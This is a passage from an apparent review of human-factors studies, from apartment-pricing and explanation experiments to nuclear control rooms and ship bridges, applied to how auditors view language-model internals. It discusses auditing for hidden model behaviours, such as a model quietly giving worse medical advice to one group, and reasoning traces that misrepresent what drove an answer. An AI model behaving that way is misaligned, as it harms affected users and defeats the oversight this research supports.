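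The last two apartments were unusual. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms. This is far too high because the formula does not include the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

People who could see the two-input model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model did. They would have done better by copying the model, which was more accurate than the participants on average. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not, even though they had every fact they needed to reject it and could see the coefficient that caused the error.

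The other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, gave a less clear result. The two-input model overpriced it by $541,000. Showing the model's coefficients did not significantly change how far people moved from its prediction, but people who saw them ended up further from the actual sale price. People given no model came closer to that price than people given any version of the model.

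The researchers wondered whether New York's extreme prices had confused people, so they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. The results were much the same.

These effects are real but modest. The gap on the three-bathroom apartment, calculated from the published test statistics, was about 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.34 in the second. With a gap of 0.19, if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who didn't see the coefficients would have moved further from the bad prediction about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the coefficients made no difference.

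### Why a warning or an early guess changed the result

The third experiment had a different purpose, which was to measure how far people shift their opinions towards a model's advice. Its 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew that there would be a model. Then they saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers calculated

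weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward a model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,500,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved $200,000 across a $700,000 gap, a weight of about 0.29. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input model, or between hidden-model predictions labeled "Model" and those labeled "Human Expert".

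The surprise was in the unusual apartments. People who saw coefficients now corrected the model about as well as people who did not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible explanations. One was attention, since anyone who prices an apartment before seeing a model has to look at the apartment, and may notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom. The other was *anchoring*, the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a number they have already seen. In the first two experiments, participants set their own price with their guess about the model's prediction still on the screen. People who understood the formula had guessed high, while those who couldn't see it often assumed that the model would account for the odd layout and guessed low. Anchoring on that low guess may have moved their own price closer to a sensible one by luck.

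The fourth experiment was designed to separate these explanations. It used only the two-input model, and its 800 participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. Half of them saw a red message above each unusual apartment that pointed out its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to consider it. This experiment had two such apartments, the second with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

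| Experiment | People | What was new | Correcting the model on the three-bathroom apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | – | Worse with visible coefficients |
| Typical US prices | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Worse with visible coefficients |
| Estimate first | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| Warning | 800 | Half saw a message about the odd layout | Worse with visible coefficients if there was no message, no significant difference with it |

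Without the message, showing the coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model, by about 0.35 standard deviations on each apartment, so anchoring on their own guesses can't fully explain the effect. With the message, people corrected the model more, and the difference between visible and hidden coefficients was no longer significant. The difference was practically zero on the first apartment. On the second, it was in the same direction as before, and the study was too small to rule out a remaining effect.

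"Distraction" may be a better word for this than the researchers' term, "information overload", because the coefficients seem to have drawn people's attention away from the apartment. The visible two-input model added only three numbers to the screen, which is too few to overload anyone. Going from two inputs to eight added many more, but had no strong effect on how well people corrected the model. On typical apartments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at pricing, which is closer to ordinary overload, but the researchers looked for that pattern only after seeing the data.

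Both remedies could be adapted to an audit. An auditor could read a conversation and write down a judgement before opening a display of activations. That is easy when diagnosing a single case but impossible when screening 10,000 replies a day. A program could also flag unusual inputs, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest. But in their experiment, the flags were always right and appeared on every unusual apartment. A real detector would miss some cases and raise false alarms on others, and people might look less carefully at whatever it left unflagged. The experiment did not test either problem.

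The same study also provides a good argument for visible coefficients. The researchers designed the trap by reading the formula, seeing that it added $350,000 for every bathroom, and working out which apartment it would misprice. They point out that this would have been much harder with a hidden model. In effect, they audited the model successfully by looking inside it. The participants were asked to price one apartment after another, not to find the formula's weak spot.

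### Longer explanations and more concepts

The apartment study mostly compared seeing a model's workings with not seeing them, but other researchers have varied how much people see. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of if-then rules that varied in length and structure. The rules described which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They had to work out what the rules recommended, check a given recommendation against them, or say whether changing one fact would change the answer.

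Longer rule sets slowed people down by about a second per extra line, so going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds. Each new concept added about six seconds. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier report from the same project, describes the same pattern.

Length may still reduce accuracy despite this result. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this made any effect of difficulty show up in response times rather than accuracy. They also recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions, so those who remained could already do the task. An auditor with fixed hours can't always slow down, and a display that takes twice as long to read halves the number of cases the auditor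 can check.

When several rules depend on the same combination of conditions, a designer can write out the combination each time or define it once under a name and use the name in the rules. Surprisingly, naming the combination made people slower, by about 8 seconds in the food version and 13 in the medical one. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

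A supernode in an attribution graph is a named combination of this kind. Someone who sees a box labeled "say D" has to learn what it contains before the label helps. Grouping features may therefore slow an auditor down at first, even though it leaves fewer items on the screen. An auditor who sees the same group in a hundred graphs could make up the lost time. Lage's participants could not, because every question involved a different alien.

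In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the number of concepts in explanations of an image classifier. These explanations give each concept a weight. For a photo that the classifier labels "bedroom", an explanation might give +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table, and weights for dozens of other objects. The researchers divided 125 people into groups that saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or just example images. Those who had concepts ticked the ones they could see in each photo.

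| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Accuracy at predicting the classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

People given 32 concepts took more than twice as long as people given 8 and overlooked a larger share of what was in the photo, but the accuracy scores were nearly the same. For the concept groups, those scores were calculated by adding up the weights of the concepts people ticked and taking the label with the highest total. They measure how well the explanation worked when people supplied its inputs, not what people concluded from it. Guessing among the four labels would give 25% accuracy.

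Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts. They base this partly on the fall in recognition and partly on participants' preferences, since 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. Nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts, and accuracy did not drop sharply at 32, so the study does not establish 32 as a limit on how many features an auditor can use. The study also included only photos for which the explanation gave the right label, so it did not measure how well people catch errors.

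### People may prefer the display that serves them worse

If preferences tracked performance, designers could choose a display by asking auditors which one they liked. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether preferences do track performance, using photos of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and it was wrong on 6 of 24 plates. It explained its judgements either by showing four photos of plates it treated as similar or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

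One group of 183 people had to predict the AI's answer. This is a common way to test whether people understand a model, but it is only a stand-in for using one. They did equally well with photos and ingredients, scoring 64% with each, and most preferred the photos. Another 65 people made their own decisions about the plates, with the AI's recommendation and explanation on the screen. Most of them preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more. Yet they caught more of the AI's errors with the photos:

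| Explanation | Right when the AI was wrong | Right when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Four similar plates | 63% | 78% |
| List of ingredients | 48% | 81% |

The question had only two possible answers, so these figures convert directly into hit rates and false-alarm rates. With the photos, people rejected 63% of the bad recommendations and 22% of the good ones. With ingredients, they rejected 48% and 19%. Only the difference in hit rates was statistically significant.

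Overall accuracy was about the same for both, but that measure can be misleading in an audit. Suppose these rates hold whatever share of the AI's answers is wrong. If fewer than one in six are wrong, people shown ingredient lists would judge more answers correctly overall, because their slightly lower false-alarm rate applies to the correct answers, which are far more numerous. They would still miss more than half of the errors. Missing a dangerous fault usually does more harm than checking a sound reply, so a study for auditors should report hits and false alarms separately.

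Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the reversal in preferences. People who had to predict the AI's answer had to study the explanations, so they liked the kind that was easier to use. People making their own decisions could skip the hard thinking and trust an ingredient list that looked sound. The researchers then watched 11 people do the decision task while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the photos. Talking through each decision may have made them study the explanations, as the prediction task did.

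Photos may also have made some errors easier to see. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a row of photos of fries made the mistake obvious. Similarly, an SAE display can show an auditor a feature's label or the passages that activate it. The passages take longer to read, but they let the auditor check the label. It is unclear whether they help auditors as the photos helped these participants.

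### Six ways to lay out a model's reasoning

A more recent study is closer to an audit of a language model. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, factual question answering and logic, then presented its written reasoning in six formats. They kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format. They planted errors in nine of these, one in each altered solution. Fifty people, recruited from classes that one of the researchers taught, reviewed a mix of correct and altered solutions and said which step, if any, was wrong.

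| Format | False alarms on sound solutions | Found the right step, among those who picked one | Chose it as most helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 3 people |
| Plain step-by-step text | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 11 |
| Several attempts and a vote | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 13 |
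| Series of sub-questions | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 11 |
| Reusable template | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 7 |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its solution, was among the worst for finding errors, while plain step-by-step text was the best. People's judgement was partly right, since they rated plain text easiest to understand, said they would rely on it most, and picked it more often than any other format as the one that made errors easiest to detect. But when asked which format best helped them evaluate a solution critically, they most often picked sub-questions, which had the highest false-alarm rate.

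The counts are small, and Lim and colleagues report no significance tests on these rates. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For false alarms (2 of 26 against 5 of 26), that probability is about 42%, so the difference is weak evidence. For finding the right step (21 of 22 against 12 of 21), it is about 0.4%, which is much stronger evidence. However, six formats make fifteen possible pairs, and comparing the best with one of the worst exaggerates the strength of that evidence.

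People noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of the altered solutions, whatever the format, with plain text slightly the lowest. The formats differed much more in whether people could locate the error, which in an audit would matter more for diagnosis than for screening. A plan and its solution cover the same material twice, which may make it harder to trace an error to one step. But structure alone can't be the problem, because sub-questions were nearly as good as plain text for finding the right step.

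None of this text is model internals, and Lim and colleagues note that such reasoning can misrepresent what determined the answer. The study also compared layouts, not levels of detail, and each format came from a different prompt, so wording and length varied too. Its clearest lesson for someone designing an SAE display is to plant known errors and count how many of them people find, because the display people prefer may not be the one that helps them.

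### How far this carries over to auditors

Most participants in these experiments worked online for a few dollars and spent minutes on the task, whereas an auditor may spend weeks on one model and learn which displays to ignore. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say results might differ with experts or other kinds of models. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect machine-learning expertise to make little difference to recognising objects in photos, but think developers might accept more complicated explanations than the public would. Expertise may not protect against distraction, though, and professional operators of complex equipment offer better evidence on whether it does.

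Auditors also have a different motive from Buçinca's participants, who could accept a recommendation and move on. An auditor's job is to doubt the model. An auditor working on a single suspicious case is therefore more like someone thinking aloud, but after hundreds of alarms in a week, that auditor may be more like a bored online worker.

The simplicity of the models gives us reason both to apply this result to SAE features and to doubt that it applies. The apartment formula fitted on one line and described the model completely, yet it still distracted people. SAE features are far more numerous, leave gaps and often have doubtful labels, so it would be surprising if they were easier to handle. But people could see that the price was wrong without the formula, because the apartment's description included the unusual layout. The coefficients could only add to that information or distract from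 it.

If a language model gives sound medical advice to everyone except patients of one insurance company, an auditor may read thousands of replies without seeing one written to those patients. A feature for that company's name, active where the company should be irrelevant, could be the only clue to this hidden behaviour. In the apartment experiments, people had enough information to judge each case without looking inside the model. Those experiments can therefore show that internals distract people from better evidence, but not how much internals help when there is no better evidence.

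## What have control rooms and ship bridges shown about how much operators should see?

Nuclear plant operators and ships' officers have the training that most participants in the apartment and food experiments lacked. They also depend on instruments, since nobody can look into a running reactor. Researchers in *human factors*, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked how much those instruments should show about a plant's or ship's automatic systems.

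Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, describe *automation transparency* as the principle that operators should be able to directly observe automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects. Engineers in some other fields call a technology transparent when its users don't notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, therefore distinguish "seeing-into" transparency, where a display exposes the automation, from "seeing-through" transparency, where the automation works unnoticed.

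Their example of the second kind going wrong is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing gave it software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb, but didn't mention the software in the pilots' manual. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots fought a system they couldn't see or understand. Boeing had considered adding a light to warn of a failure in this system. But Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that designers should expose everything. Electronic stability control in cars works silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and they think a radical seeing-into design for advanced automation would almost certainly overload operators.

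### State, reasons and outcome

Designers who want to expose automation often follow the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. *Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is going on: noticing the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. An "agent" here is any automated system that pursues a goal. For software that steers a ship, the model's three levels might look like this:

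| SAT level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state and goals | Turning 20° to starboard to avoid a collision |
| 2 | Reasons | A ferry is crossing from starboard and has right of way |
| 3 | Projected outcome, often with its uncertainty | The ship will pass about a mile behind the ferry |

These levels describe what the information is about, while the unit, component and aggregate levels describe how much of the model each reading covers, so any level from one scheme can be paired with any level from the other. A list of active SAE features gives an auditor something like level 1 information in very fine detail, and an attribution graph gives some level 2 information.

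In experiments, each level's display also includes the information from the levels below it, so if people do better with level 3, the cause could be the projection or just the larger amount of information. Skraaning and colleagues add that different designers, even in the laboratory that developed the model, put the same kind of information at different levels. They found the results too inconsistent to count the model as validated.

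*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) compared detailed reasons with a summary rating. In the experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from a program that was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, they saw only how the program weighed speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. In the other half, they also saw how it reached its advice and what it expected from each vehicle. With the fuller display, they used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload.

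About half of the students also saw a label saying whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The label made no difference overall, although the students clearly paid attention to it. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good. In an auditor's terms, hits and false alarms rose together, so the label changed how suspicious the students were without making them better at telling good advice from bad. A probe score could have the same effect if an auditor sees nothing else, though an independent probe's score might carry more information than the program's own two-level rating.

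Earlier experiments with similar tasks suggest caution about showing people the reasons for advice, too. In some, fuller displays made people agree with the advice more often, so most of the gain came from accepting good advice. In one, people with fuller displays rejected less of the bad advice than people with sparser ones. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that people checked the automation less when it was more transparent. Apparently, people can accept a good explanation instead of checking, and checking is the auditor's job.

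### Nuclear crews with two kinds of automation

Students choosing imaginary vehicles are doing something very different from running a control room. Skraaning and Jamieson report three more realistic experiments, with licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant.

Two of them concerned small automatic devices spread around the plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists five kinds: controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure, interlocks block dangerous actions, limitations and protections keep readings within set bounds, and programs switch groups of equipment on or off in sequence. Skraaning and Jamieson call this component-level automation, but "local automation" is a clearer name here because their components are pumps and valves, not parts of a neural network.

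Local automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank is leaking and a controller opens the inlet valve further to keep the water level steady. The level looks normal, but an operator who can see that the controller has been opening the valve for the past hour has a clue that something is wrong. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) includes this sort of camouflage in a list of ways that automation fails.

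The experimental displays showed each device's current activity beside the equipment it controlled. Separate pages let operators follow controllers and programs in detail, and the system reported its activity in spoken or written messages.

In the other experiment, from 2009, a single program ran the start-up procedure for the whole plant, from cold to 50% reactor power. Jamieson's slides, which Johnsen (2011) reproduces in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, show two displays made for the program. One showed its current and planned activities, and the other showed its progress through the procedure. If something went wrong, the program paused until an operator had dealt with the problem and pressed "Continue".

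van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, went through the results measure by measure:

| Measure | Local automation (two experiments) | Whole-plant program (one experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | No difference in one, better in the other | No difference |
| Workload, as operators rated it | Lower | No difference |
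| Response to plant upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detecting deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Achieving the task's goals | Better | No difference |

Situation awareness improved in the local-automation experiment whose messages explained why equipment had failed, but not in the one whose messages reported only what had failed. This fits the SAT distinction between state and reasons. However, operators rated their own awareness on a questionnaire, which van de Merwe and colleagues suspect captures confidence more than awareness.

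It is unclear how well the less successful of these two displays worked. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (2002) describes two simulator experiments from the same laboratory, probably the same pair. It reports that the earlier experiment showed no clear effect on how well operators and automation performed together, but suggested specific changes to the display, and that the later one showed a clear effect. If these are the same experiments, two displays built on the same principle gave different results with the same sort of operator, so the details of the design matter as much as the decision to show more.

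### Why showing the whole-plant program didn't help

Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that the principle extends from local devices to agents. But the start-up experiment differed from the others in several ways, any of which could explain its result.

Overload is one possible explanation. Skraaning and colleagues cite this experiment as a case where transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their core tasks. Van de Merwe and colleagues similarly suggest that the crew could not watch the plant and the program at once, and that the extra displays drew their attention. Distraction looks better supported than overload, because operators did not report a higher workload. If so, the problem would be the same as with the visible coefficients in the apartment experiments.

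The separate displays may have made this worse, since operators had to look away from the plant to read them. But the local-automation displays also included separate pages, so separation alone doesn't fully explain it.

A third possibility is that the displays made people check less. According to Jamieson's slides, operators liked the design and trusted the automation more with it. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that operators verified less information about the plant and noticed fewer deviations. These findings fit together well, but showing that trust was the cause would require more evidence, for instance that the operators whose trust rose most also missed the most deviations.

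The content also differed. A valve's position is evidence about the plant, whereas "Step 14 complete" is evidence about the program, which can keep marking steps complete while a pump is failing. Operators said the displays gave a good overview and helped them predict what would come next, but that they didn't know what to do when the program paused.

Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 data for cases where operators had lost track of what the automated plant was doing, which might have explained the results. They found 17 probable cases, had experts examine them, and concluded that performance had not declined as expected. They also call the experiment "complicated". It varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty as well as transparency, and its operators had never worked with automation that took control of the whole plant. With more practice, the operators might have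 learned when to ignore the new displays.

Accounts of what was compared also differ. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe crews who supervised the program with and without its displays, while Jamieson's slides compare crews with and without the program. If the slides are right, handing the start-up to the program could have impaired detection whatever the displays showed.

An experiment that kept the program but moved its information next to the pumps and valves would settle part of this question. Until then, the result is a reason for caution, especially when an auditor supervises an auditing agent. That auditor is in much the same position as these crews, and a display of the agent's progress through its checklist could draw attention away from the model being examined.

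### Thirty-four navigators

Van de Merwe (2023) divides the work of a ship's collision-avoidance system into detecting objects, assessing the risk of collision, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues varied how much of this navigators could see. They created 16 traffic situations of varying complexity and asked 34 navigators to interpret the system's output. They used four levels of transparency, which showed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

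Navigators had better situation awareness when the system was more transparent, and their workload was no higher. In complex traffic, their awareness fell, their workload rose, and they took longer to understand the system. The exception was comprehension, the middle part of situation awareness, because navigators given enough transparency still understood the system's reasoning in heavy traffic. Detailed displays therefore helped in the situations where designers might be most tempted to simplify them.

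Navigators took longer when they could see the system's reasoning, and the researchers advise care in time-critical applications. For an auditor, the delay matters most in screening, where three more seconds for each of 10,000 replies add up to more than eight hours. It hardly matters when diagnosing a single case. The experiment measured awareness, workload and time, so it is evidence that navigators understood the system better, but that doesn't guarantee they would catch its mistakes.

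### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of the experiments reach different conclusions about whether transparency helps operators in general. Van de Merwe and colleagues started with 1,575 papers and kept 17 experiments, over half of them military. They saw a promising effect of transparency on situation awareness and performance, without extra workload. A larger meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in 2023 covered 81 studies, and later researchers cite it for a similar conclusion. But Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found 46 eligible experiments and concluded there is little evidence that designers can apply transparency as a general principle.

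The difference is partly due to method. Van de Merwe and colleagues compared the directions of the results because the studies reported their statistics too unevenly to pool. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi averaged the effect sizes from ten comparable experiments and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

These two statements can both be true of the same evidence. Rajabiyazdi used a random-effects model, which assumes that transparency really does help more in some settings than in others. If τ² is the variance of these true effects, v the variance that chance adds to each study, and k the number of studies, then the uncertainty of the average is

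standard error ≈ √((τ² + v) / k)

In an invented example, ten studies have true effects that average 0.3 standard deviations in favour of transparency, with τ = 0.6 and v = 0.1. The standard error is √(0.46 / 10), or about 0.21, so if the ten results also average 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.72. Because that interval includes zero, a careful statistician would not claim an average benefit. Someone reading the ten papers one by one would expect about three significant benefits, one significant harm and six unclear results, and might fairly call that a promising trend. For a designer, the range of effects to expect in a new setting matters more than the average. Here that range is roughly −0.95 to 1.55, so transparency could be very helpful or clearly harmful.

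The reviews also compare different things. Rajabiyazdi's main comparison is between displays that differ by one type of information, whereas many experiments in the other reviews add two or three types at once. According to Rajabiyazdi, Sargent and colleagues did not explain how they grouped their studies. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias (the tendency of journals to favour positive results) or assessed the quality of the studies, and some papers omitted figures needed for the calculation.

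The narrative review's breakdown by task may be its most useful part for auditors. Benefits were clearest when people had to accept or reject a system's proposals, which is close to verifying an auditing agent's explanation. They were also fairly consistent when people supervised automation and stepped in when necessary, apart from the start-up experiment. When people only monitored automation, which resembles screening, the results were unclear, and most of those studies didn't measure performance. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other non-experts, so the overall results reflect professional operators less than the review's subject suggests.

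### Showing what the parts are for

Transparency research asks how much of the automation to show. Another tradition starts from the plant and asks how to describe it. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed an *abstraction hierarchy*, which describes the same equipment at five levels. Here it is for a condenser, where seawater running through tubes cools the steam from a turbine and turns it back into water:

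| Level | The condenser at this level |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help generate electricity safely |
| Abstract function | Water in equals water out; heat lost by the steam equals heat gained by the seawater |
| General function | Condensing steam, circulating coolant |
| Physical function | The states of particular pumps, valves and tubes |
| Physical form | Where these are and what they look like |

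Moving up the table answers the question of why something is there, and moving down answers how it does its job.

*Ecological interface design* uses this analysis to decide what a display should contain, and draws the relationships so that an operator can see when one of them fails. Suppose that 1,000 kilograms of steam enter the condenser each second and 990 kilograms of water leave it, while the water level inside stays the same. Both flows may be within their normal ranges, so neither sets off an alarm. But if the display also shows the difference between them, which should be zero, the operator can see that 10 kilograms a second are leaking out, even without having anticipated that particular leak.

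Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested whether this works in practice. Six licensed crews operated a simulated 1,200-megawatt plant. The analysis covered only the operator in each crew who was in charge of the turbine side, which included the condenser. Everyone used three kinds of display: a computer version of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version with small trend charts and other graphics, and an ecological version with mass and energy balances.

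Each crew went through six scenarios. The plant's written procedures covered the fault in three of them, but nobody had anticipated the faults in the other three, and the operators had to reason them out. The researchers also separated the five to ten minutes before the first alarm from the 30 to 40 minutes after it. An expert in the room gave points for actions on a list that other experts had drawn up beforehand.

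The ecological displays had a marked advantage in only one of the four combinations, noticing unanticipated faults before an alarm. In the others the displays performed about equally well, and display type made no significant difference overall (p = 0.41). The statistical interaction behind the finding was significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variance, after an adjustment for workload. That is a fair result for only six operators, but the sample is still small, and the expert who awarded the points could presumably see which display was in use. The theory also predicted an advantage in dealing with unanticipated faults after the alarm, but the study did not find one.

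This is still the most encouraging result here for anyone who wants auditors to see inside models, because hidden behaviours are unanticipated faults and usually set off no alarm. It does not show which part of the design helped, because the ecological displays differed from the others in both information and graphics. Ham and Yoon focused on the information in their 2001 work on fault diagnosis, giving students functionally abstracted information about a simulated nuclear plant, such as what a group of equipment was supposed to achieve. Lau and colleagues do not consider this a full test of ecological design, since it left out the characteristic graphics, and they note that students might behave differently from operators.

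### Where a neural network differs from a plant

Auditors and plant operators both have far more readings than they can follow, look for rare faults, and may see normal output while something compensates for a fault underneath. We can reasonably expect attention and trust to work in similar ways for both. The analogy is much weaker for what the readings mean.

Engineers gave every pump in a plant a function and documented it. Rasmussen's hierarchy organises this knowledge, so the designer of an ecological display can look up what belongs at each level. Nobody assigned functions to the neurons of a language model. Researchers have to infer what a feature or a group of features does, and they may be wrong, whereas the operators in these experiments could generally assume that a valve labelled "open" was open. A few circuits are understood well enough to be displayed by function. For the circuit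 that completes the sentence about Mary and John, a display could show whether the model had detected the repeated name, suppressed it and copied the other name, so an auditor could see which of these steps had failed.

Probe scores and layer averages are aggregations, so they aren't the network's version of the abstract levels. An average over 28,672 neurons combines small parts into a large one, while a mass balance relates measurements through a physical law, so the operator knows what the answer should be. The nearest equivalent in a neural network is an attribution graph, where the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. But those sums are correct by construction, whether the model is being honest or lying, so an auditor can't use them to detect a fault the way an operator uses a mass balance to detect a leak.

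Skraaning and colleagues doubt that plant operators could fully understand automation based on neural networks. They suggest aiming for "attainable comprehension", which means giving operators the means to work out a simplified rationale for what an opaque system does, partly to build trust in its decisions. But an auditor needs a rationale that testing could prove wrong, and a simplified one may leave out the part that would have failed the test.

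Finally, a display can reveal a leak by comparing how the plant is working with how it should work. But a hidden behaviour in a language model may be exactly what its training produced, with every layer computing what its weights specify. Similarly, the software on the 737 MAX did what its designers intended when it received a false reading. A display of departures from the model's normal operation would therefore show nothing unusual, unless someone could first specify what the model should be doing inside.

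## How can one display offer both a summary and the detail behind it?

A layered display is meant to serve both screening and diagnosis. It shows a summary first, and the auditor can then open the detail behind it. The idea is much older than language models, and researchers have tested it on maps, documents and hospital records.

### Overview first

*The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996) gives the best-known rule for doing this: overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand. Shneiderman printed the rule ten times, once for each project that had led him to rediscover it. It is a rule of thumb from design work, and he calls it only a starting point.

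For an AI medical assistant, the overview could be a chart with a dot for each of the day's 10,000 replies, placed by time and coloured by a probe score. The auditor zooms in on an afternoon with many red dots, filters out replies that score below 0.5, and clicks on a dot to read the reply and its active features. Shneiderman adds three more tasks: finding related items, extracting a selection for use elsewhere, and keeping a history of the user's steps. Most prototypes of the time had no such history. It matters more in an audit than in most jobs, because a second auditor has to be able to see what the first one opened and skipped.

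Shneiderman also thought that an overview with an adjoining detail view could handle a zoom factor of 3 to 30, and that larger jumps needed views in between. Going from a single score to the 25,000 SAE readings for one reply is a factor of about 30 × 30 × 30, so by his rule it needs two intermediate views, perhaps a score for each sentence and then groups of related features. Shneiderman was writing about pictures, so the factor may not apply to scores, but an auditor who jumps straight from one score to a long list of features still has to work out how the two are related.

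Hornbæk and Hertzum (2011) distinguish the overview, a panel on the screen, from overviewing, the activity of getting an overview. They complain that researchers rarely discuss how the two relate, and that Shneiderman's examples all concern the panel. So an audit screen can include an overview panel without giving the auditor an overview.

### Maps, documents and split attention

*A Review of Overview+Detail, Zooming, and Focus+Context Interfaces* (Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson, 2008) covers experiments on displays that offer both a summary and detail. An *overview-and-detail* display shows the two at once, like an online map with a small inset of the wider region. A *zooming* display shows one after the other. A *fisheye* display enlarges the part in focus and shrinks what surrounds it.

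In one experiment, people read scientific documents and then wrote summaries or answered questions. Some documents had page thumbnails beside the text, and others used a fisheye layout that shrank most paragraphs until the reader clicked on them. People read fastest but understood least with the fisheye layout, while they were slowest and understood most with the thumbnails. A screen that hides what its designer considers minor may save an auditor time in the same way, because the auditor leaves some of the material unread.

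An overview can also get in the way. In an experiment with zoomable maps, the overview inset slowed people down when the map already adjusted its labels to the zoom level. People also remembered locations better without the inset, though they preferred having it. In another experiment, people followed routes on a map of London and connections on a circuit diagram. They were up to 56% faster with a single screen that was sharp in the middle and coarse at the edges than with the alternatives, which included an overview and a detail view on separate monitors. The experimenters attributed the difference to switching between views, which may also be a problem for the nuclear crews.

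Zooming has worked better than several side-by-side views when people had little to keep in mind, and worse when they had a lot. An auditor comparing a suspicious reply with a sound one has a lot to keep in mind, so the two should probably be on the screen together. One browser for large trees of categories did well when the labels on the visible branches gave strong clues to what lay further out, and poorly when these clues, which researchers call *information scent*, were weak. A rising score for "possible deception" gives an auditor a better idea of where to look than a rising "anomaly index" does.

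Cockburn and colleagues conclude that offering both a summary and a detailed view can improve on a single fixed view. They also find that research gives designers no clear guidance on which combination to use, because the results depend so much on the task.

Most of these overviews were smaller versions of the full view, such as thumbnail maps, so users could see where to zoom in. But a probe score is a calculated number, and a score of 0.31 doesn't show which sentence or feature produced it. The experiments therefore probably make moving from summary to detail look easier than it would be for an auditor.

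### A tenth of the data

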